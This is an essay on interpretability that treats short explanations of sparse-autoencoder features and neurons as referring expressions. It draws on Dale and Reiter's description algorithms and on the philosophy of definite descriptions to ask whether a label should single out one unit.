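# Explanations of Model Internals as Referring Expressions

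## Units inside a model and the sentences written to explain them

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Much of it relies on short phrases, such as "legal terms and court case references", that researchers attach to a single part of a network to describe what makes that part active. Language models now write millions of these phrases, and other language models grade them. Linguists have long studied referring expressions, the phrases a speaker uses to get a hearer to pick out one particular thing. The question here is whether a phrase attached to part of a model should also have to let a reader pick out that particular part.

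### Neurons and features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer. A neuron is the smallest working part of the model. It takes a weighted sum of incoming numbers, applies a simple function and outputs one number, called its activation. When the activation is well above zero, researchers say the neuron is active, or that it fires.

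Many neurons can't be described in a short phrase, although neurons seem like the obvious units to explain. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual hypothesis is that this results from superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at a time.

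If that is right, the combinations are the better thing to explain, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding them. It is a small second network. Its encoder takes the model's activity at one place, a list of numbers x, and computes from it a much longer list of activations f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. Its decoder then rebuilds the original list as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

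Here b is a constant and each d is a fixed direction in the space of the model's activity. Training reduces the sum of the error in the rebuilt list and a penalty on the total size of the activations. The penalty drives most activations to zero on any given token. Each entry in the long list is a feature. Like a neuron, a feature gives one number per token, so the same methods of explanation apply to both. Both are called "units", a term that *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) extends to anything that yields a single number for each input.

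The number of features a model has depends on who trains the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues split one layer of 512 neurons into as few as 512 features and as many as 131,072. The SAE in *DECODE* (2026) splits the 3,584 dimensions of activity in Google's Gemma-2-9b into 16,384 features, a common number today. Researchers often train a separate SAE for every layer, which multiplies the total. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection of SAEs for Qwen models, has about 80,000 features for each of the 64 layers of the 27-billion-parameter model, or more than five million in total.

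In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on a single layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly one million, four million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. In a sample of ten million tokens, 65% of the 34 million features never fired, leaving about twelve million that did. They trained such large SAEs because rarer concepts seem to need a larger SAE before they get a feature of their own.

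The distinctions between features can be fine. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a feature that fires only on apostrophes, though not on all of them. Removing it mainly makes the model less likely to predict an "s" next. Two other features in the study also fire on apostrophes, one in words like "I'll" and the other in words like "don't".

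### From activating texts to a sentence

Twelve million features are too many to read through by hand, and so are a model's neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the 2023 OpenAI work that started the current practice, used GPT-4 to write and grade an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and GPT-4 did worse than human explainers, although over 1,000 neurons got an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

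Researchers kept using the approach anyway, and explainers improved. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) found that sentences written by the open model Llama 3.1 70b scored about as well as a human's, and put the cost of a million of them at $200. Google's Gemini Flash Lite writes the sentences by default on Neuronpedia, the public directory where many researchers look up features, according to *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026).

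Paulo and colleagues give the fullest description of the three-step procedure. They first run ten million tokens of web text through the model and its SAE, recording where each feature fires. Then, for a given feature, they give the explainer (the language model that writes the explanation) 40 snippets of 32 tokens each. Brackets mark the active tokens, and a list after each snippet gives their strengths. They instruct the explainer to describe concisely what the examples have in common and not to list alternative guesses. For one feature, the snippets included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the explanation began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Finally, a judge, usually another language model, uses the explanation to predict where the feature fires in a fresh set of snippets.

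An explanation depends heavily on which snippets the explainer is given. Given only the strongest activations of one feature, the explainer in this study described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or shields. Given a sample from the whole range, it added the words "buff" and "Buffy", as in the television series, and the judge's accuracy in telling activating from non-activating texts rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the wider sample made the explanation worse. The strongest examples produced a clear explanation, descriptions of food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. The wider sample produced a confused one about articles and prepositions, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. The breadth of an explanation therefore depends partly on the sampling, whatever the explanation is for.

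### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

Three ways of scoring are in common use, and they differ in what the judge has to predict.

In detection, the judge reads whole snippets and decides whether the unit fires anywhere in each one. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating snippets per feature, so a judge who guesses gets about half of them right. The activating snippets were spread evenly from weak to strong activation. In one worked example from their prompt, the explanation is about American football positions, and the correct answer is yes for a snippet about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and no for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

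Fuzzing is a narrower test. The judge sees each snippet with some tokens marked and decides whether those are the tokens the explanation describes. The judge should answer no for a sentence about football coaches with "about" and "men" marked, even though its topic matches the explanation.

Simulation is the oldest of the three and comes from the OpenAI work. The judge predicts how strongly the unit fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and a score around 0 means none. Cunningham and colleagues rescaled activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and tested on a mix of strongly activating and random fragments. They reported scores for the first five features in one of their SAEs, including 0.33 for "parts of individual names, especially last names" and −0.11 for "actions performed by a subject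 or object".

Simulation is the hardest task for the judge and the most expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70b costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and between $3,600 and $18,700 by simulation, depending on how one extracts the predictions. Even the cheapest method costs far more than writing the explanations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) names Delphi, the open-source toolkit that Paulo and colleagues released, and OpenAI's simulation method as the two dominant systems.

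The same sentence can get very different scores from different methods. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature explained as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The explanation scores 0.9 on fuzzing, because the judge readily accepts a marked "is", but 0.43 on detection, because such verbs appear in nearly any text. Another explanation, about web addresses containing query parameters, scores 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the judge must work out which part of the address activates the feature. Across 800 explanations, fuzzing and simulation produce fairly similar rankings (a correlation of 0.75), while the rankings from detection and simulation are much less similar (0.44).

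The median detection score in one of their tests was 0.74, against 0.51 for explanations assigned at random. That gap is evidence that the sentences carry information about their units. The exact value of a score is less reliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored features while changing incidental choices such as the random draw of test texts. Average scores barely changed, but the ten best features on one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best on another, whether scored by detection or simulation.

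Fuzzing has its own problem, which Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, traced to the way software builds the test items. In fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, the non-activating snippets carried more marks than the activating ones, averaging 3.6 against 1.9 for GPT-2. A rule that ignores the explanation and only counts marks reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges, although Chen gave the rule the number of marks that non-activating snippets carry. The problem undermines the absolute scores, but Chen did not find that published rankings of features are wrong.

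### One unit at a time

This procedure involves only one unit at a time. The explainer sees the texts that activate one feature, the judge gets one explanation, and the non-activating snippets are usually drawn at random from the corpus. Oikarinen and colleagues make this explicit in a formula that covers 19 earlier evaluation methods. The score depends on one unit, one set of inputs and one text, and an explanation is meant to approximate in words how that unit's activation depends on the input.

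Their small example shows how much such a test can do. It uses six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that fires on the first three. A word's score is the number of pictures on which the neuron fires and the word is true, divided by the number on which at least one of those holds. "Dog" scores 2/3 because it leaves out the cat. "Animal" scores 1/2 because it also includes the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. "Pet" scores 1 because it is true of only the three pictures on which the neuron fires.

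Explanations of real features often need this strictness. Neuronpedia described a feature of Qwen3-4b as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to write new sentences and test them on the feature. The feature activates on "can't", but "won't" and "don't" produced no activation. Experiments on that unit alone were enough to show that the old explanation was too broad.

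Suppose the network with the pets neuron has a second neuron that fires on the same animals and differs from the first only on pictures outside the set of six. "Pet" gets a perfect score for both neurons and may be a fair account of either. But a reader who has only the word cannot tell which neuron it was written for, and no score computed on one neuron and those six pictures will show this problem. The apostrophe features are a real example, since "fires on apostrophes" is true of all three. A more extreme one is the phrase "plural nouns", which McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted on 101 different features in a single hand-labelled collection.

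In everyday talk, people constantly have to pick out one thing among similar ones, and they mostly do it without noticing. A guest leaving a party, whose coat is in a pile on the bed, asks the host for "the grey one with the hood", because "a coat" would be true of everything else in the pile too. If two coats fit that description, the guest adds something about the buttons. Phrases like this are called referring expressions. They are meant to let the hearer find one particular thing, and whether they succeed depends as much on the other things present as on the thing described.

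The explanation "plural nouns" can be true of a unit and equally true of a hundred others, just as "a coat" describes one coat and many others. A reader can learn something from it about what kind of thing the model keeps track of, but not enough to find that unit again or be sure that a colleague means the same one. McCann observes that researchers who trace a model's behaviour to labelled features, or steer it with them, already treat each label as though it referred to one definite object. The question is whether an explanation must apply to no other unit to justify that treatment, or whether being true of its own unit is enough.

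## Distinguishing descriptions and the algorithms that build them

When computer scientists tried to make programs write plain English, they needed the programs to describe an object so that a reader could tell which one was meant. A program that writes manuals for electronic equipment, for example, may store every switch and power supply under an internal code, but the code means nothing to the person doing the repair. The program has to find a phrase, such as "the black power supply", that fits only one of the power supplies. Researchers call this task referring expression generation. In *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, Dale and Reiter (1994) gave the task the definition that most later work uses and compared several procedures for carrying it out.

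### When a description singles something out

Dale and Reiter begin with the context set, which is everything the hearer is attending to at the moment. One member of it is the target, the thing the speaker means. The others form the contrast set, and its members are the distractors. Every object has a list of properties, each of which pairs an attribute with a value (colour: black, size: small). A description is a set of properties, and it is a distinguishing description if it meets two conditions:

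- C1: Every property in the description is true of the target.
- C2: For every distractor, at least one property in the description is false of it.

Suppose the target is a small black dog, and the distractors are a large white dog and a small black cat. "The black dog" meets both conditions, because "dog" rules out the cat and "black" rules out the other dog. "The small dog" works too. "The small black animal" doesn't, since it also fits the cat. No single property has to rule out every distractor, as long as each distractor lacks at least one of the properties in the description.

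These two conditions concern only the objects. Dale and Reiter add one about the hearer:

- C3: The hearer knows, or can easily perceive, that C1 and C2 hold.

In an example from the literature, a passenger tells a stranger on the bus to get off one stop before she does. Exactly one stop fits that description, but the stranger can't identify it until the passenger gets off, which is one stop too late. Similarly, asking for the magenta plug doesn't help if the hearer can't tell magenta from maroon, and neither does naming a component's manufacturer if the hearer would have to take the component apart to find out who made it.

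### Four units that respond to nouns

The same conditions can apply to parts of a network, if the properties describe what makes a unit fire. Imagine a model with four units that all respond to nouns:

| Unit | Number | Animacy | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | plural | animate | scientific text |
| B | singular | animate | fiction |
| C | plural | inanimate | scientific text |
| D | plural | animate | fiction |

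The units are invented, but their labels resemble those in the hand-labelled collection that McCann studied, which includes "plural animate nouns", "singular animate nouns" and "plural inanimate nouns". In some notes, the annotators add that a feature activates in "scientific contexts".

Let A be the target. "Plural" is true of A, so it meets C1, but it rules out only B and leaves C and D. "Animate" rules out only C. "Scientific text" rules out both B and D. None of the three is enough alone, and the only pair that leaves just A is "animate" and "scientific text". "Plural" and "animate" also leave D, and "plural" and "scientific text" also leave C.

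Put this way, the problem is set cover, which computer scientists already knew. In set cover, we are given a collection of items and some subsets of it, and we must choose subsets that together include every item. Here the items are the distractors, and each property of the target corresponds to the subset of distractors it rules out. A distinguishing description is a set of properties whose subsets together cover the whole contrast set.

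Finding some cover is easy. As Krahmer and van Deemter point out in their 2012 survey, *Computational Generation of Referring Expressions*, a program can list every property of the target, and if that list doesn't single it out, no shorter one will. Finding the shortest description is as hard as finding the smallest set cover, because the translation also works in reverse. Given any set cover problem, we can invent a distractor for each item and a property for each subset, and the shortest description of the target then gives the smallest cover.

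Finding the smallest set cover is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of its size, and one could exist only if P equals NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, late November 2026) described that question as still unsolved. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and Dale and Reiter accept that some algorithm might do well on nearly all realistic ones. Even so, *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), which is about describing objects in photographs, lists finding the shortest identifying expression as an open challenge.

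### Full Brevity, the Greedy Heuristic and the Incremental Algorithm

Dale and Reiter cared about the length of descriptions because of Grice's maxims, which are principles of cooperative conversation. Under these maxims, needless words can mislead a listener. Dale and Reiter compared algorithms that interpret the requirement to be brief more or less literally.

The most literal is Full Brevity, which Dale had proposed in 1989. It tries every description with one property, then every description with two, and so on, and stops at the first that rules out all the distractors. For unit A it tries three single properties and then at most three pairs, so it needs no more than six attempts to reach "animate" and "scientific text". If the target has n properties and the shortest description uses k of them, the number of attempts is at most

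C(n,1) + C(n,2) + … + C(n,k)

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i properties out of n. When n is much larger than k, this grows roughly like n to the power k. Dale and Reiter work out some cases. With 10 properties and a description of three, there are 175 candidates to check. With 20 and four there are over 6,000, and with 50 and five over two million. A laptop can now get through two million simple checks in seconds, so their examples are less alarming than they were in 1994. But with 1,000 properties and a description of five, the count passes eight trillion.

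Dale's Greedy Heuristic, unlike his Full Brevity algorithm, does not guarantee the shortest description. At each step it adds the property that rules out the most remaining distractors, then removes those distractors. It stops when none are left. For unit A, it starts with "scientific text", which rules out two units, and then adds "animate", which rules out C, producing the same description as Full Brevity.

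The Greedy Heuristic does not always find the shortest description. Dale and Reiter give an example with seven cups, in which the target is large, red and plastic. "Plastic" rules out four of the other six cups, while "large" and "red" rule out three each, so the heuristic chooses "plastic" first. One of the two remaining cups is small and the other is blue, so the heuristic has to add both "large" and "red", which produces "the large red plastic cup". But "the large red cup", which omits the heuristic's first choice, would have been enough, because "large" rules out three of the six cups and "red" rules out the other three.

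The running time of the Greedy Heuristic is roughly the number of available properties times the number of distractors times the length of the final description. A related procedure, Reiter's Local Brevity, takes about as long. It starts from a distinguishing description, deletes any unnecessary properties, and replaces several properties with one where possible.

The Incremental Algorithm, which Dale and Reiter introduced and recommended, doesn't look for the best property at all. It works through the attributes in a fixed order of preference. For each attribute it asks only whether the target's value rules out at least one distractor that is still in play. If so, it adds the property for good; otherwise it moves on. With the order number, animacy, domain, the run for unit A goes like this:

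1. "Plural" rules out B, so it goes in. C and D remain.
2. "Animate" rules out C, so it goes in. D remains.
3. "Scientific text" rules out D, so it goes in, and the algorithm stops.

The output, "plural animate nouns in scientific text", keeps all three properties. "Plural" is unnecessary because "scientific text" also rules out B, but the algorithm never removes a property once it has added it. The result depends on the order of the three attributes. Three of the six possible orders produce the full description, and the other three, including both that start with domain, produce the short one.

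The algorithm also chooses how specific each value should be. It starts from the everyday word and moves to a narrower one only if that rules out more distractors. Suppose the target is a chihuahua and the distractors are another chihuahua and a Siamese cat. Both "dog" and "chihuahua" rule out only the cat, so the algorithm uses "dog". If the distractors were all poodles, it would use "chihuahua". An explainer faces the same choice between "legal terms" and "citations of court cases", but without a contrast set it has no basis for deciding how narrow to be.

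Dale and Reiter put the Incremental Algorithm's typical running time at the number of distractors times the length of the description. This estimate doesn't include the number of available properties, because the algorithm doesn't compare them. Van Deemter (2002), in *Generating Referring Expressions*, notes that the estimate assumes most of the attributes the algorithm examines end up in the description, and that in the worst case it has to go through the whole list. In an SAE of realistic size, with 16,384 features, describing one feature with three of 100 available properties takes the Greedy Heuristic about 4.9 million tests of a property against a distractor, and typically takes the Incremental Algorithm about 49,000. Both are quick if each test is a table lookup, but if a language model has to judge each one, only the smaller number is practical.

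They recommended the Incremental Algorithm partly for its speed and partly because people also include words they don't need, so redundant output may sound more natural than the shortest possible phrase. Its weak point is that somebody has to supply the order of preference, and n attributes can be ordered in n! ways, or more than 3.6 million for ten. In *Is It That Difficult to Find a Good Preference Order*, Krahmer, Koolen and Theune (2012) report that in earlier tests the algorithm came closer to human descriptions than the Greedy Heuristic when given a good order, and did worse when given a bad one. They ranked attributes by how often people mentioned them. For pictures of furniture, five human descriptions gave as good an order as all 165. For photographs of people, where there is much more to mention, the output kept improving slightly with more examples, but most of the improvement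 came from the first ten. They concluded that only the top of the order matters much. Nobody has an equivalent ranking for the properties of units, though a few dozen careful human explanations might be enough to start one.

### Negation, relations and graphs

The early algorithms deal with one target at a time and join simple properties with "and". Much of the later research that Krahmer and van Deemter survey loosens these restrictions.

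Van Deemter added "not" and "or". In one of his examples, three of five dogs are black, and two of those three are poodles. No combination of "dog", "black" and "poodle" using only "and" picks out the third black dog, because the properties it has are also true of the black poodles. "The black dog that is not a poodle" does pick it out. Explanations of features often need "not" too. For example, a feature that fires on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't" is hard to describe without it. "Or" is mainly useful for referring to groups, such as "the white dogs and the poodles", and doesn't help single out one object. Allowing every combination of "and", "or" and "not" brings back the steep growth in computation, but van Deemter's algorithm stays manageable if it stops after trying simple properties and their negations.

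Van Deemter also found that the Incremental Algorithm can fail even though a description exists, when an object has two values for the same attribute. Suppose the target is a type of desk that both Philips and Sony bought. The algorithm picks "bought by Philips" because that rules out more of the other desks than "bought by Sony" does, but it then cannot distinguish the target from another brown desk that Philips bought. "The brown desk bought by Sony" would have worked. His remedy is to include both buyers. Text has many overlapping categories like these. For example, a passage can be both legal and medical, and a unit may fire on either.

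A description can use relations to identify one object through another. With two cups and two tables, neither "the cup" nor "the table" identifies a single object, but "the cup on the table" does if only one of the cups is on a table. One way to handle relations is to draw the scene as a graph, with objects as points and relations as arrows between them. A property such as "red" becomes an arrow from an object back to itself. A description is then a small graph that fits over the large one in exactly one place. Each arrow has a weight, and the program looks for the description with the lowest total weight. It behaves like Full Brevity if all the weights are equal, and its descriptions are closer to what people say if common properties have lower weights.

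More recently, researchers have used neural networks for the whole task. In *Pento-DIARef*, Sadler and Schlangen (2023) used the Incremental Algorithm to describe puzzle pieces on computer-generated boards, and trained networks to reproduce its descriptions from the pictures. The best network chose the right sentence almost every time, but it needed both help detecting the pieces and carefully designed training boards. On randomly filled boards, colour alone or colour and shape together nearly always singled out the target, so the training data contained few examples of other descriptions. The researchers had to choose the distractors to make each kind of description about equally common. General-purpose models can also include more detail than is needed. In *Ref-Adv* (2026), GPT-4o often added many redundant details when asked to write referring expressions for objects in images.

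### From objects to units

Most of this carries over directly to interpretability. The units are the objects, the explanation is the referring expression, the explainer is the speaker, and the hearer is the researcher or judge who uses the explanation. C1 is close to what a detection score measures, which is whether the explanation is true of its unit. C2 has no counterpart in a score that involves only one unit. C3 excludes explanations that the user can't apply. For example, if two units differed only in how they respond to some signal deep inside the network, a sentence about that signal could meet C1 and C2, but a judge who sees only text couldn't use it.

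The contrast set is less obvious. Two people in a room can see what else is there, but the writer of an explanation doesn't know which other units a reader will have in mind. Dale and Reiter noticed a similar difference in a transcript of two people assembling garden furniture. The two said things like "the long bolt" to each other, while the printed instructions gave the length in inches, perhaps because their writer couldn't know which other bolts would be lying around. An explanation in a public directory such as Neuronpedia is more like the printed instructions.

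There is a deeper difference in what the properties are about. A dog is black, but a unit isn't plural. The nouns it fires on are. "Plural" in the table is short for a condition on inputs, and it can mean two things: that the unit fires only on plural nouns, or that it fires on all of them. (It also means that dropping "plural" from the description of A changes which inputs the description covers, even though A remains the only unit that fits.)

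The choice between "only" and "all" matters when one unit is a narrower version of another. For example, a new unit E might fire on plural animate nouns in scientific text, but only on the names of insects. Every statement of the form "fires only on such-and-such" that is true of A is also true of E, because E fires on a subset of A's inputs. No combination of these statements can therefore separate A from E. *Logical Form Equivalence* (van Deemter and Halldórsson, 2001) gives a quick test for this problem. For each object, the test collects everything that shares all of the object's listed properties, which is called its satellite set. If the set contains anything besides the object itself, no conjunction of those properties can single the object out.

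To distinguish A from E, an explanation must also include the claim that A fires on all plural animate nouns in scientific text, which is false of E. Detection tests both halves of such a claim, but if the non-activating texts are drawn at random, A and E will differ on few of the texts. If no available property separates two units, an explanation can still use a phrase of the form "one of the Xs", the fallback Dale and Reiter suggest for objects. For example, "one of several features for plural nouns" would at least avoid implying that it identifies a particular one.

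Real units also don't have yes-or-no entries like those in the table. Suppose 90% of A's activations fall on plural nouns, and 60% of B's do. Whether "plural" rules out B then depends on the chosen threshold. Krahmer and van Deemter list sharp yes-or-no properties among the simplifying assumptions of the early algorithms, and they describe one system that couldn't rely on them. It told road crews where to spread salt on a freezing night. The area at risk consisted of thousands of points on a map, too many to list, so the program searched for a phrase that described the area approximately, such as "roads above 500 metres". A phrase like this can include roads that won't freeze and leave out some that will. The designers required the phrase to cover every road at risk. Krahmer and van Deemter add that one could instead assign a penalty to each kind of mistake and choose the phrase with the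 lowest total.

The icy roads are a better model for an explanation than the dog and the cat. Like the roads, the texts that activate a unit are too many to list, and any short phrase covers them only roughly. If C1 holds only to a degree, so does C2, and it is then useful to ask how often readers given an explanation pick the right unit instead of a similar one.

The last difficulty is that there is no ready-made list of properties to use as the table's columns. Dale and Reiter estimate that a physical object has perhaps 10 or 20 properties that a speaker could mention. But a unit may respond to grammar, topic, spelling, position in the sentence, the next word or something that no linguist has named. Two units that agree on number, animacy and domain may differ in a property that the table leaves out.

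Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives*, rebuilt the Incremental Algorithm to work without a fixed list. They used a language model to propose descriptions of the target and a language model to judge whether each description is true of each object. Ordinary code then computes the share of distractors that each description rules out. For unit A, "plural" scores 1/3, "scientific text" 2/3, and "animate" with "scientific text" 1. If no description reaches 1, the program sends the best ones back to the proposing model to add a detail, for up to five rounds. Like a standard explainer, the proposing model is not given the distractors, but here the program checks its proposals against them. The system singled out targets accurately. Across this and two other tasks, the researchers found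 that language models were good at generating alternatives but less reliable as judges, particularly when the judgement was theoretical.

A failure to find a distinguishing description is also harder to interpret when the supply of properties is open-ended. With a fixed table of properties, satellite sets can prove that two units can't be told apart. Van Deemter showed that if the properties form an endless list, a search will find a distinguishing description in finite time if one exists, but will never stop if none does. English phrases form such a list. So when an explainer gives two units the same explanation, the units may respond to the same thing, or the explainer may not yet have proposed the phrase that separates them.

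## Identifying a unit and characterising what it does

Whether it matters that two units share an explanation depends on what people do with explanations. The argument that it does matter runs like this:

1. Researchers use explanations to make claims about particular units, such as "the model uses its plural-noun feature to choose between 'is' and 'are'".
2. A claim like this is about one unit only if its description picks out one unit.
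3. An explanation can predict when a unit fires without picking that unit out.
4. So researchers should judge explanations as distinguishing descriptions.

McCann comes closest to making this argument, and every step of it is open to objection.

The argument depends on the difference between saying what kind of thing something is and saying which one it is. In *Show me the cup*, Boleda, Padó and Baroni (2016) call these two jobs of language characterisation and individuation. They illustrate the difference with a scene that contains a mug, three books and no pencil. When Adam asks Barbara for the mug, she agrees. When he asks for the pencil, she can't see one. When he asks for the book, she has to ask which one he means, although "book" correctly describes all three.

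They also trained a neural network that takes a noun and between two and five pictures, and either points to a picture or protests that the noun doesn't pick out exactly one. The network measures how well the noun matches each picture and adds up the results, because a very low total suggests that nothing fits and a high one suggests that several things do. A judge in a detection test has no way to protest, and because the test involves only one unit, the question of which unit is meant never arises.

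### Claims about particular units

Claims about particular units are easy to find. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) claims that feature 15968 fires on symbolic-mathematics tokens, such as "matrix", "rows" and "theta". It also links feature 4205 to procedural and evaluative language, such as "think" and "remember", but warns that this feature responds to common function words too. The habit McCann noticed in work on steering also appears in work on model auditing and on circuits, which are maps of how units influence one another.

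But not everyone who reads explanations cares about particular units. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the philosophy of science to list what makes an explanation of a neural network good. The list includes accuracy, simplicity, falsifiability and the ability to unify many observations, but not applying to only one part of the network. Someone who wants to know roughly what a layer represents could read many unit labels without needing to find any of those units again.

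So the first step of the argument is true of some uses of explanations and false of others.

### What "the plural-noun feature" refers to

The idea that a claim about "the" so-and-so requires there to be exactly one goes back to Russell's *On Denoting* (1905). In his analysis, "the father of Charles II was executed" means that someone fathered Charles II, that nobody else did, and that this person was executed. If any of the three parts is false, so is the sentence. By this standard, "the plural-noun feature promotes plural verbs" is false of a model with two plural-noun features, even if both promote plural verbs. Russell admits that people say "the son of So-and-so" of a man with several sons, but thinks "a son" would be more correct. McCann similarly advises that when a paper reports that a model uses a feature with a certain label, readers should take it to mean one of the features with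 that label.

*Reference and Definite Descriptions* (Donnellan, 1966) argues that Russell overlooked much of what people do with descriptions. Suppose someone finds Smith's body and says, "Smith's murderer is insane." The speaker doesn't know who killed Smith and is talking about whoever did. Donnellan calls this the attributive use. Now suppose Jones is on trial for the murder and behaving oddly in court, and an onlooker says the same sentence. The onlooker is talking about Jones, and would be even if Smith had in fact killed himself. In this referential use, the description is one way to direct the listener's attention to Jones, and his name would work as well.

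Researchers often use a label referentially, to pick out a particular feature they have in mind. If a team has been studying feature 4051 and calls it "the plural-noun feature", the team means 4051, even if other features also fire on plural nouns. A label can pick out a feature even when it describes that feature inaccurately. The Qwen feature labelled as detecting "n't" turned out to be narrower than its label, but an experiment on "the n't feature" would still have been an experiment on that feature, just as a question about "the man drinking a martini" is about a particular man even if his glass contains water.

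There is a serious objection to requiring that a unit's description identify the unit, because papers and directories usually give the unit's number as well. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, has a table that lists feature 7827 of layer 25 with the description "references to specific tech products and their features". The philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished two tasks in making a statement, identifying something and attributing something to it. According to Cohen's lecture notes *Strawson* (2008), if the identification fails, nothing is attributed. In the table, the number already identifies the feature, so the description seems to need only to attribute something to it.

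One reason is that a feature's number identifies it only within a single SAE. McCann cites research in which nominally identical training runs produced different sets of features, so feature 4051 in a retrained SAE may have nothing to do with plural nouns. A reader looking for a similar feature in the new SAE can use only the verbal description.

Another reason is that some claims and instructions are attributive, meaning they are about whatever fits the description. Donnellan contrasts two ways of saying "Bring me the book on the table." If the speaker has a particular book in mind, a helper can succeed by bringing that book even if it is lying beside the table. But if the speaker has only heard that someone left a book on a prized antique table, the helper must bring a book that is on the table. Suppose a company requires staff to be alerted whenever "the deception feature" fires, and an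 engineer has to apply this rule to a new model. Nobody has a particular unit in mind, so if eight features fit the phrase, the engineer has to guess which one to monitor, or monitor all eight.

The philosopher Saul Kripke also replied to Donnellan, distinguishing what a sentence literally means from what a speaker conveys with it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Descriptions*, 2004). The onlooker in court conveys something about Jones, but the sentence itself is still about whoever murdered Smith. Similarly, "the plural-noun feature" may be clear within the team that studies 4051, but someone who reads the phrase in the summary of their paper, without the number, has only its literal meaning to rely on.

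Russell's condition is too strict as it stands. "The table is covered with books" doesn't imply that the world contains only one table. A common answer is that context limits what the speaker is talking about, much as Dale and Reiter limit a description's competitors to the things the hearer is attending to. *The Real Problem with Uniqueness* defends this answer against most of the standard counterexamples, but also presents a harder case involving a genuinely attributive use. Zoltán Szabó goes further in *The loss of uniqueness*, arguing that Russell had no substantive argument for building uniqueness into the meaning of "the". An example in the encyclopedia entry supports this view. It sounds natural to say that John went to the doctor, and in fact went to two because he wanted a second opinion.

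I don't think the argument about explanations should depend on how this dispute over one English word turns out.

The important question is whether the units that share a label also share the behaviour in question. In another of the entry's examples, a detective at the crime scene declares that the murderer of Smith is insane, not knowing that a whole cult killed Smith and that all its members are insane. People are torn over whether the detective spoke truly. A claim about "the" plural-noun feature is wrong in the same forgivable way if every plural-noun feature in the model promotes plural verbs. But if only one of them does, a reader who tests another will fail to reproduce the result.

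### How far prediction goes

McCann gives a short proof of the third step, that an explanation can predict a unit's activity without identifying the unit. If two units have the same explanation and fire on the same test texts, they must get the same detection score, so a high score can't show which of them the explanation is for.

An obvious objection is that this covers only units that the test texts can't separate anyway. McCann concedes that the assumption is strong, and expects the scores of similar units to be close rather than equal. One can push the objection further, because a sufficiently accurate explanation does single out its unit. Take two units, f and g. Let d be the share of texts on which exactly one of them fires, and let e(f) and e(g) be the shares of texts on which the explanation makes a wrong prediction about each. On any text where the units disagree, a single yes-or-no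 prediction must be wrong about one of them. Therefore

e(f) + e(g) ≥ d

If e(f) is less than half of d, then e(g) must be more than half of d, so the explanation fits f better than g. An explanation that predicted a unit's behaviour perfectly would distinguish it from every unit that ever behaves differently.

The explanation has to be very accurate. Suppose f and g each fire on one snippet in 1,000, and half of the snippets that activate one also activate the other. Then d is 0.1%, and the explanation needs an error rate below 0.05%, or fewer than one mistake in 2,000 snippets. A typical detection test for f uses 200 snippets, half of which activate it. A judge who flawlessly applies a broad explanation, one that covers everything that activates f or g, gets all 100 activating snippets right. A random snippet that doesn't activate f has about a one-in-2,000 chance of activating g, so in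 roughly 19 tests out of 20 none of the other 100 snippets activate g, and the broad explanation gets the same perfect score as one that fits f exactly.

So prediction could in principle ensure identification, but the usual tests come nowhere near the precision required.

### Generality and other purposes

Even someone who accepts all this might reject the conclusion, on the grounds that good explanations are supposed to apply to many things. The law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure is no worse for being true of every gas. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count unification as a virtue and complain that current interpretability methods neglect it. They measure it by comparing the probability that an explanation E gives to a set of observations together with the probabilities it gives them separately:

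log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

averaged over the observations that might turn up. An explanation has a high value if it ties the observations to one another.

By this measure, giving a hundred units the same label doesn't unify them, because each label describes one unit without relating it to the others. A statement that the model has many plural-noun features, each for a different kind of text, would unify them, but writing it requires knowing how they differ. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value precision, by which they mean that an explanation makes risky predictions and rules out other possible observations. This is different from ruling out other units, though a label that rules out more inputs will often rule out more units as well.

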